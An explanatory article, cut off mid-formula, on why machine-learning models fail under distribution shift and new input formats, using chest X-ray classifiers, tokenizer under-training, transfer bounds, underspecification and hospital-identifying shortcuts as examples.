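# Out-of-distribution generalisation: why models fail on unfamiliar data formats, and why new data cannot simply be added to a deployed model

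## What makes data out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. It matters whenever people use a model outside the setting in which its developers built and tested it, for example when a second hospital starts using a diagnostic program, or when a language model receives a question in a layout that was rare in its training text.

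Suppose developers train a chest X-ray classifier at one hospital. The classifier takes an X-ray image and returns a probability that the patient has pneumonia. It is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training examples are X-rays, each paired with a correct answer, called a label. The training algorithm runs a batch of X-rays through the function and compares each output with its label using a loss function, which gives low scores to good answers and high scores to bad ones. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the average loss, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. After many thousands of these steps, the average loss on the examples is small.

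A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so developers keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on these held-out data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 70% of their patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

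Why should a good result on the held-out 20% carry over to next month's patients? Write X for the image, Y for the correct label, f for the model and L for the loss. A distribution P gives every possible pair of image and label its probability of turning up. The *risk* of the model under P is its expected loss:

R_P(f) = E_P[ L(f(X), Y) ]

Risk is the average loss over infinitely many cases drawn from P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. Developers have only n examples, so they compute the average loss over those, (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption that connects this average to the risk, which is that the examples are independent draws from P. If so, the average approaches the risk as n grows, and a model that minimises the average will come close to minimising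 the risk.

If the second hospital's patients come from another distribution, Q, the relevant risk is R_Q(f), which the argument does not cover. The model may still do well under Q, but the held-out test cannot show that it will.

A *same-source test* uses held-out data from the sources that supplied the training data, while a *shifted test* uses data chosen from another source, time or format. Zech and colleagues ran both. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with pneumonia above a random case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.750 on held-out NIH patients and 0.695 on patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It scored 0.725 on X-rays from an Indiana network, which was not significantly different from the NIH score. However, the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia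 cases, so a modest drop would have been hard to detect.

A model may score lower on a shifted test because the cases are harder. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested eight classifiers trained on Stanford X-rays on 420 images from the NIH. Both the models and the radiologists scored lower at detecting enlarged hearts on the NIH images than on the Stanford ones.

### Three kinds of shift

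Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift are distinguished by which factor has changed.

In *covariate shift* the inputs change and the relation between input and answer stays put:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X)

Suppose the X-ray classifier's hospital begins to admit much older patients. The mix of images changes, but the relationship between an image and its diagnosis, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners and imaging protocols beside patient populations as common causes of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates them, because older patients have different chests, whereas a new scanner produces a different image of the same chest. Covariate shift would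 not harm a model that had learned P(Y|X) correctly for every possible image, but real models have learned it, at best, for the kinds of images that were plentiful in training.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the look of each class stays the same:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, it flags 5% of patients. Suppose the true rate has risen to 5%, and a certain shadow is 50 times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in X-rays without it. In August, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.999), or just under 5%. In January, the probability is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.95), or about 72%. A model that still uses August's rate will report pneumonia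 far too rarely. This is fairly easy to correct if the new rate is known, since Castro and colleagues note that developers can then reweight the training examples of each class to match it.

*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer for the same input:

P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X)

Label shift moves P(Y|X) as well, as the January sum shows, so the formula alone does not separate the two. The difference lies in the individual case. In a pneumonia season each patient's correct label is what it always was, and only the odds attached to an ambiguous image move. Under concept shift the second hospital would put a different label on the very same X-ray, perhaps because its radiologists draw the line around "pneumonia" elsewhere. (Terms vary here: Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, and Tamang and colleagues call it semantic shift and include the arrival of entirely new classes.)

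Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the NIH's labels with those that other groups later gave to the same images. For pneumonia, agreement on positive cases was as low as 10%, measured by F1 score. They argue that differences in labels, more than differences in images, explain why X-ray models perform poorly on other datasets, and they suggest that users treat a model's output as "NIH pneumonia" rather than simply pneumonia. Part of their evidence is that models predicted some findings, such as enlarged hearts, well across datasets but not others, which they would not expect if only the images had changed. I would not rely too heavily on that inference.

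 A blurrier scanner would also spoil the detection of a hairline fracture sooner than that of an enlarged heart.

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and the NIH's were 47. Pneumonia was labelled on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, and different text-reading programs produced the two sets of labels. The fall in AUC from 0.750 to 0.695 could therefore have several causes. Label shift alone would not explain it, because AUC compares cases with pneumonia against cases without it, regardless of how many there are of each.

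### New proportions and new kinds of input

The three formulas don't show whether the new inputs could have occurred in the training data at all, which matters a good deal for new formats. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Some shifts change how often inputs within the training support occur, while others bring in inputs from outside it. People often use "out-of-distribution" for both, but the two cases warrant quite different expectations of the model.

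*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, describes the data in the first situation as a mixture of groups whose proportions differ between training and use. Suppose that 95% of the first hospital's X-rays come from a fixed machine and 5% from portable machines at the bedside. In a test on 1,000 X-rays, the classifier gets right 912 of the 950 from the fixed machine (96%) and 30 of the 50 from portable machines (60%). Its average accuracy is 94.2%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the defined group it handles worst, is 60%.

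Then the classifier moves to a hospital where 80% of X-rays are portable, about the same share as at Mount Sinai. If it handles each group as well as before, its accuracy there will be 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67.2%. The model and the kinds of image are unchanged, but the new mix raises the error rate from about 6% to about 33%. Checking the worst-group accuracy beforehand would have revealed this risk, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies and so cannot fall below 60% for any mix of these two groups.

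In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and most birds got the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model trained in the usual way scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This happened because the background could serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but is unconnected to the task.

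The floor holds only while the kinds of images within each group stay the same. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group, the performance of one earlier method that had performed well on the original data fell by about 34.7%.

Developers cannot compute a lower bound on a model's performance for inputs outside the support of the training data, meaning kinds of input that the training data never include. When only the proportions change, they can at least reweight the training examples. If portable X-rays make up 5% of the training set and 80% of the cases in use, each one counts 16 times. If a kind of image makes up 0% of the training set, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Castro and colleagues conclude more generally that there are no guarantees about performance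 on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

A phone photograph of an X-ray is such a case. Doctors already send each other these photographs for second opinions. The photograph shows the same chest as the original digital file and should get the same label. But it may also show glare, a tilted frame, or moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen. The original file has none of these.

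A model may still work on unfamiliar data, even though nothing guarantees it. Rajpurkar and colleagues also gave their eight classifiers phone photographs of 668 X-rays. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and true answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All eight did worse on the photographs, but the average fell only from 0.570 to 0.534, and five of the eight did not differ significantly from radiologists who had the original images. The conditions were fairly favourable, because a physician photographed the X-rays on a monitor, holding the phone steady and centring the lungs. The result is therefore little evidence of how these or other models would handle a crooked snapshot of a film held up to a window.

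A new format usually falls outside the support of the training data, as the photographs do. Patients vary gradually, and a large hospital will have seen at least a few of almost every kind. But format tends to depend on equipment and software settings, so a hospital that stores every X-ray in one format produces no examples of any other. Some cases fall in between. Koh and colleagues point out that a group may be present in training but extremely rare, and a new hospital with the same scanners and similar patients may send images that could just as well have come from the old one. Not every shift reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because accuracy dropped on them, and they list others on which it did not.

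### Relative to which training set?

Data is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, so applying the term requires knowing what that set contains. *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) provides more than 10,000 photographs and simulated photographs of chest X-rays. For a classifier trained on that collection, a similar phone picture of an X-ray is in-distribution.

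Somebody usually knows what data an X-ray classifier was trained on, but outsiders often don't know this about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that many of the text collections behind such models are undisclosed or only partly documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, lists training data among the topics on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies.

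Developers train a language model in stages, first on a huge amount of text and then on smaller sets of instructions and preferred answers, and each stage has its own distribution. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from the first stage but not the second. The model may then have the knowledge it needs and still fail to follow the instruction.

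Suppose doctors at the hospital start sending phone photographs, and the classifier handles them badly. The obvious remedy is *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, newer set of data. The technique is routine, and Zech and colleagues' own classifiers began as networks trained on everyday photographs. But whether a few thousand labelled phone pictures will fix the problem depends on why the model fails on them when the chest in the picture is the same, and on what the hospital's tests can show about inputs that the test set did not contain. The hospital also needs to know how training on the new pictures will affect the rest of the classifier's work, including the accuracy it has already measured and relied on.

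## How a new format fails at the input stage

A diagnostic program processes a phone photograph of an X-ray in four steps. It decodes the file into a grid of numbers, then resizes the grid and rescales the numbers. The network's layers turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, called *features*, that summarise the image, and a final layer turns the features into a probability. An unfamiliar format can cause a loud failure, in which the program stops with an error message, or a silent one, in which it returns a probability that looks normal.

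### From file to numbers

Obvious failures tend to occur at decoding. If the software cannot read a file type, it stops, and the staff know they have no result. But a file that opens may still be read incorrectly. Some X-ray files use 0 for black and others use 0 for white, so a program that ignores the difference passes on some chest X-rays as negatives.

Text files have the same problem. Older Windows programs store a curly apostrophe as the number 146, which the closely related Latin-1 encoding reserves for an invisible control character. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) identified the characters in a sample of public code that had no entry of their own in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8, a current language model. These control characters made up 39% of the cases, and the researchers attributed them mostly to files read with the wrong encoding.

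The software then resizes the image. A chest X-ray may be 2,500 pixels wide and the network's input only 250, so each new pixel averages a block of 10 by 10 old ones. A fracture line two pixels wide fills a fifth of a block, so it keeps a fifth of its contrast. Because the training images lost the same detail, this loss alone creates no mismatch, but a difference in image shape does. Code that squeezes a wide photograph into a square makes the chest narrower, and code that crops it may cut off the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects.

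It is hard to judge by eye which kinds of damage to an input will hurt a model's performance. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI systems 273 questions that combined text, sound and pictures, and damaged the inputs in ways that left them understandable to people. Even heavy blur and very low resolution lowered scores only slightly, while visual noise lowered them by at least 7 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2% on clean inputs, 85.1% at low resolution and 73.6% with noise. The questions came from general benchmarks, though, and blur would do more harm in tasks that depend on fine detail, such as spotting a hairline fracture.

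Rescaling can go wrong without any visible damage to the picture. Suppose the training images had pixel values p from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the range of an 8-bit file. The code computes

x = (p / 255 − 0.485) / 0.229

where 0.485 and 0.229 are a mean and a standard deviation that developers commonly carry over from a large collection of everyday photographs. Black becomes −2.1 and white becomes 2.2, so every number the network met in training lay between those two.

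A new scanner then saves 12-bit files, with values up to 4095. The same code converts a white pixel to (4095 / 255 − 0.485) / 0.229, which is 68. Only the darkest sixteenth of the scale falls within the old range. The program raises no error, because the file opens and the grid has the right shape.

A network processes input in an unfamiliar format as it would any other. In many networks, each layer computes weighted sums, replaces negative results with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. If we ignore the constants that each layer adds, an input 30 times as large gives a final score 30 times as large. The last step converts a score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 1 gives 73%, while a score of 30 gives a probability that falls short of 100% by less than one in ten trillion. This is a rough sketch, since some networks rescale each input internally, which would undo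 part of the effect. Still, the classifier can assign a probability near 100% to an answer without any evidence for it.

A simple range check would catch the value of 68. It would not catch a program that caps every value at 255, because the results all fall within the expected range, even though fifteen-sixteenths of the original scale has become pure white.

### What the phone photographs changed

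The eight classifiers that performed fairly well on phone photographs were the top eight available from 94 entries in a public competition. Each entry combined between 8 and 32 networks. In *CheXphotogenic*, the first report of the experiment, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) ran every team's code unchanged and replaced the original test images with the photographs. The physician taking the photographs had five seconds for each one, to imitate a busy clinic.

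Average AUC fell from 0.871 to 0.856, but the drop varied widely between findings. In the 2021 paper, the correlation with the true answers fell from 0.643 to 0.580 for enlarged hearts and from 0.621 to 0.571 for fluid around the lungs, but barely changed for fluid inside them. On fluid around the lungs, seven of the eight models did significantly worse on photographs than radiologists did on the originals, although the models had also done worse than radiologists on the originals.

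For that same finding, AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.950. Unlike AUC, the correlation depends on the cut-off that turns a model's scores into yes-or-no answers. If photographs come out slightly pale, every patient's score may shift in the same direction, which leaves the ranking unchanged but moves some patients across the cut-off. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the hospital could recover part of the loss without retraining by choosing a new cut-off for photographs.

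### From text to tokens

A language model's input stage has a different weak point, the tokenizer. This program cuts text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Developers build the vocabulary by starting from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until they have perhaps 50,000 or 250,000 tokens. Each token has its own list of numbers, called a vector, and the model computes with these vectors instead of the letters.

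The vectors start random, and training adjusts them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains why some never improve. In most models, a training step changes a token's input vector only if the token occurs in that step's text. A token that never occurs keeps its random vector, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. If each step shrinks the vector by one part in 100,000, less than 1% of its length is left after 500,000 steps. Either way, the vector contains no information about what the token means.

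Developers often build a vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that never appear in the training text. Land and Bartolo picked out the 2% of tokens whose vectors looked least trained and prompted each model to repeat them. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. GPT-2 XL had 67 such tokens. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 200, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same collection for the vocabulary and the model, had 10. In most models, severely under-trained tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

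Many of these tokens are oddities that few users will ever type. In StarCoder2, a model for program code, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026). Others are ordinary features of a file format. In GPT-2, the tab looked untrained, as did the carriage return, a character that Windows text files put at the end of every line. Two files can therefore look identical on screen even though one gives the model an untrained vector on every line. Land and Bartolo suspect that GPT-2's developers removed these characters from the training text and that nobody removes them from users' text.

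Newer models have closed some of these gaps. Zhang, Tong and colleagues measured typical vector lengths in Qwen3.8-27B of 0.93 for ordinary tokens and 0.23 for rows of the table that no text can select. Only 13 of the 256 single-byte tokens were still at about the starting length of 0.23, and those 13 bytes cannot occur in correctly encoded text.

A token's vector can be well trained but unsuited to the text in which the token appears. When Qwen3.8's vocabulary has no token for a character, the tokenizer splits it into bytes. These pieces make up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian text and 45% in Amharic. The researchers argue that the model learned the byte vectors mainly from rare Chinese characters, emoji and similar characters, so it has to read Amharic using vectors it learned for other purposes. They did not measure how well it answers in Amharic.

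Failures caused by poorly trained tokens are usually silent. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. A model described the library correctly when the name was written with a space in the middle. Without the space, the name is a single token, and the model described a game about building forts. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) offers broader but weaker evidence. It compared different ways of cutting the same text into tokens, and found shorter vectors in the texts where the choice of cut affected the result.

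### From features to an answer

A model can be written as h(g(x)), where g is the layers that turn an input x into features and h is the step that turns those features into an answer. If g loses a shadow on the lung, no choice of h can recover it. If the features still contain the shadow but h maps them to the wrong answer, developers can keep g and retrain only h, which usually takes far fewer labelled examples than retraining both.

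*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues, investigated which of these happens. It used 20 datasets to test 15 models that take both images and text. The best models recognised everyday objects well, even in paintings and sketches, perhaps because they had trained on similar pictures. The paper calls every model's answers on medical and molecular images near-random. That is fair for tissue slides, where GPT-4 was right 47% of the time and guessing gives 50%, but too strong for skin lesions, where GPT-4 scored 49% and guessing among seven types gives 14%, although a specialised model reached 96.5%.

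The researchers considered three explanations: the models may not understand the technical terms in the question, they may not extract the relevant features from the image, or they may extract the features but fail to connect them to the right term.

One test of whether the models understood the terms added background on the field and a description of each category to the prompt. Average accuracy barely changed for most models, but GPT-4's fell by 23 points. On some two-way choices GPT-4 dropped to around 5%, far below chance, which suggests that many of its answers came in a form the scoring could not use. A comprehension test gives better evidence of the models' understanding, with two of them scoring above 9 out of 10 on questions about the prompts.

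The team tested the features with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that only takes weighted sums of its inputs. They froze CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and trained the probe on its features. CLIP identified 22% of skin lesions when prompted directly, and the probe identified 84%. Features from the open models gave comparable results, so the features did contain the information needed to identify the lesions. The team therefore attributed the failures to the mapping, the h in the formula.

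This is partly an argument by elimination, but it has some direct support. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, without changing g, raised GPT-4's score from 45% to 84% on a four-way chest X-ray task. Such examples did not consistently improve results on molecules, where something else may be missing. A probe may also use a shortcut when its training and test images come from the same dataset. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

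Retraining only a model's final layer can help show where it fails on a new format. A hospital could freeze its X-ray classifier, train a new final layer on a few hundred labelled phone photographs of X-rays, and test it on other photographs. If accuracy recovers, the frozen layers still extract usable features from the new format. If it does not, useful information was probably lost before the final layer, and retraining that layer will not be enough.

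### Converting the new format into the old one

The simplest remedy is often to convert the input and leave the model unchanged. For the 12-bit scanner, the code divides by 4095 instead of 255, and white becomes 2.2 again. If the converter also saves the result as an 8-bit file, it merges every 16 neighbouring shades into one. This loses detail that a radiologist might want, but a classifier trained on 8-bit images never had that detail. Matching the range may not be enough. If the old images came from software that had boosted their contrast, the converted scans will look greyer than anything in the training set. For text, Land and Bartolo advise using identical preprocessing when building the vocabulary, training the model and running it, which prevents this kind of mismatch.

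A converter can approximately recover the original images only if the change of format keeps different images different. Glare can erase those differences. If it whites out part of a lung, a chest with a tumour under the white patch and a chest without one can produce the same photograph. No converter can then determine from the photograph whether the tumour is there, and any plausible lung tissue it fills in is a guess. Adding glare is much easier than removing it, and Phillips and colleagues wrote software that makes digital X-rays look like photographs. Developers can test a classifier on the resulting images or retrain it on them, but retraining changes the model rather than the input.

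Text sometimes allows an exact conversion. Tang and colleagues' method replaces a faulty token with several familiar ones that spell the same string, so no information is lost. They called a token faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. Across ten models, the replacements repaired 85% of faulty tokens and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. Five of the models were also tested on practical tasks, such as copying a string or answering a question about a name, and accuracy on inputs with faulty tokens rose from 45% to 68%. In Qwen3.8, 5% of the faulty tokens had no alternative spelling.

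A converter can also damage inputs that were fine. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce faulty tokens in Qwen3.8, which repaired 41% of those tokens but increased the total number of faulty ones. Removing "rastructure", for example, broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it. Their final method changes only the faulty tokens and leaves every other input as it was.

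None of this helps when the content has changed along with the format. Suppose the 12-bit scanner belongs to a children's hospital and the classifier was trained on adults. The converter can give a child's X-ray the right file type, size and brightness range, but the chest is still a child's, and there is no adult original to recover. Conversion may even make matters worse, because software that might have rejected the original file will now accept the converted scan and return a probability.

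## Why training data do not settle behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can misclassify a new X-ray even when it receives an accurate copy. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are correct on the training examples. Those parameters also determine the outputs on all other inputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. The closest thing to a general guarantee is a limit on how much a model's risk can change when the data distribution changes.

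### A bound that runs out

Take a fixed model f whose loss on any case lies between 0 and B. The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. If p and q are the probabilities of a single case, then

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ L(f(x), y) · [q(x, y) − p(x, y)]

where the sum runs over all cases. Let A be the set of cases that are more probable under Q than under P. Cases outside A add nothing positive to the sum. Inside A each loss is at most B, so the sum is at most B · [Q(A) − P(A)], and no other set has a larger gap than A. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, so

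|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ B · TV(P, Q)

The classifier in the earlier example moves from a hospital with 5% portable X-rays to one with 80%. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.75. The error rate was 5.8% at the first hospital, so the bound allows a rate of up to 80.8% at the second, where the actual rate was 32.8%. The bound is correct but loose, because it allows for a model that gets every additional portable image wrong.

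The bound is uninformative for phone photographs. Let A be the set of all phone photographs. The new source produces only phone photographs and the training source produces none, so Q(A) = 1, P(A) = 0 and the distance is 1. The bound then limits the change in risk to B, which already follows from every loss lying between 0 and B. The same happens whenever the supports of P and Q do not overlap.

Two shifts at distance 1 can have very different effects. The phone photographs did the eight competition classifiers little harm on average. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite extreme in language models trained from scratch on letter puzzles built from two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA.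 The models scored 100% on combinations they had been trained on. When trained on three of the four two-step combinations, they scored 0.01% on the fourth, although it used the same two operations. These were toy models trained on an artificial task, but they show that near-total failure can happen.

Zhao and colleagues explain such failures with a version of the bound that replaces B with 2B and adds a term for the limited number of examples. That term is valid only if the model was chosen independently of the examples, so it suits held-out data better than the training data for which they state it.

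Total variation also counts differences that no model would care about. If a new scanner prints a tiny date in the corner of every image, the distance is 1 again. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a measure that depends on the family of models in use. Let d be the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Let f* be the model in the family with the smallest combined error on both distributions, and call that combined error λ. Taking risk as the error rate, the argument has three steps:

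R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(f*) + Pr_Q(f ≠ f*), because f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or the two disagree

Pr_Q(f ≠ f*) ≤ Pr_P(f ≠ f*) + d, by the definition of d

Pr_P(f ≠ f*) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(f*), because wherever two models disagree, at least one is wrong

Together they give

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + λ

If no model in the family uses the printed date, the date adds nothing to d. This approach assumes that λ is small, meaning that some single model in the family does well on both sources. Checking that assumption requires correct labels from the new source, and it fails if the second hospital uses different criteria for "pneumonia".

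This refinement helps little with deep networks. The flexibility that makes them useful also means that a network can usually learn to tell phone photographs from digital originals. Such a network and one that always answers "no" disagree on nearly every phone photograph and almost never on an original, so d is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### Same score, different model

Both bounds take the model as given, but the same data and code can produce many models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much those models differ. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

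Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak almost everybody is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/T, where β is the daily transmission rate and T is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference, but not β or T separately. β = 0.3 with T = 10 and β = 0.7 with T = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data. Under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. More case counts from the same weeks would not distinguish between them.

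A deep network has millions of parameters instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the starting parameters. Accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the 50 models. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs could therefore differ by 5 points or more on pixelated ones, and the small differences in their ordinary scores did not predict which would do better.

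The spread depended on the kind of damage, and for brightened images it was only 0.3 points. A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection was more accurate on every kind of damaged image that the researchers list, but its spread was not reliably smaller. It was only 0.8 points on pixelated images, but 1.9 points on low-contrast images, more than twice that of the smaller model.

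An experiment on retinal photographs is closer to the hospital's problem. Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and smaller sets produce noisier scores, but the researchers checked and found that noise was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two copies that they compared in detail gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

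So if a hospital retrains its classifier on the same data, the new model may get the same test score but handle phone photographs differently. The old model's good record on such photographs would not show that the new model handles them well.

In an underspecified problem, a good model is among the candidates, but ordinary training does not favour it over the others. More testing can help to pick it out. This differs from a conflict between the training data and the task, where the most accurate model on the training distribution is the wrong one to choose because it uses a shortcut that predicts the answer only there. Testing on data from the same source will then favour the shortcut.

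Training data do not always determine whether a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of the language model BERT that rated how similar two sentences were. Every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, the versions differed widely in how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

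### Recognising the hospital

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the shortcut raised the test score. The researchers had 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana network. They trained one model on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The AUCs were as follows:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai test combined | Indiana test |
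|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Despite its overall score of 0.931, the joint model had barely improved at telling sick patients from healthy ones within a hospital. On Mount Sinai's patients alone, it did about as well as the model trained only there (0.805 against 0.802), and on the NIH's patients it did no better than the NIH model. The large apparent gain must have come from comparing patients across hospitals.

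A program can get most of those comparisons right just by identifying which hospital each X-ray came from. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. If a random pneumonia case is paired with a random case without pneumonia, the pneumonia case will score higher about 73% of the time. The two will tie about 25% of the time because they come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half a correct comparison. This gives an AUC of roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test set and got 0.861.

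A program can use this trick only if it can tell where an X-ray was taken, which the researchers found was very easy. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which looks different in different hospitals. But the token was not necessary, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. The team divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that scanner settings, image processing or file compression leave traces throughout the image.

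The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is of little use here. If the family of models includes a hospital detector, d is at least 0.999 for these two hospitals, so the bound allows almost any error rate, but the NIH model's actual drop at Mount Sinai was modest.

The hospital detector was a separate network, so its success shows only that the information was available. An experiment that controlled the disease rates gives better evidence that the pneumonia models used it. The researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the combined test and 0.641 in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on familiar hospitals, but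 the improvement did not carry over to a new one. Indiana had few pneumonia cases, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain (the 95% interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap between the two tests is far too large to be chance.

The shortcut in this experiment arose from pooling data from two hospitals with different disease rates, but shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by hand.

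The study dates from 2018, but more recent classifiers have similar trouble. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year further into the pandemic. The network may have relied on a shortcut, but the patients and the virus may also have changed.

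### Straight lines and constant answers

Shortcuts are partly a problem of feature combinations missing from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A camel in a meadow combines familiar features in a new way, so the model has to *extrapolate*, that is, give an answer outside the support of its training data.

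What it does there depends heavily on its architecture. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, a rule called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). With one input x and one layer of such units, the network computes

f(x) = b + Σ a_i · max(0, w_i x + c_i)

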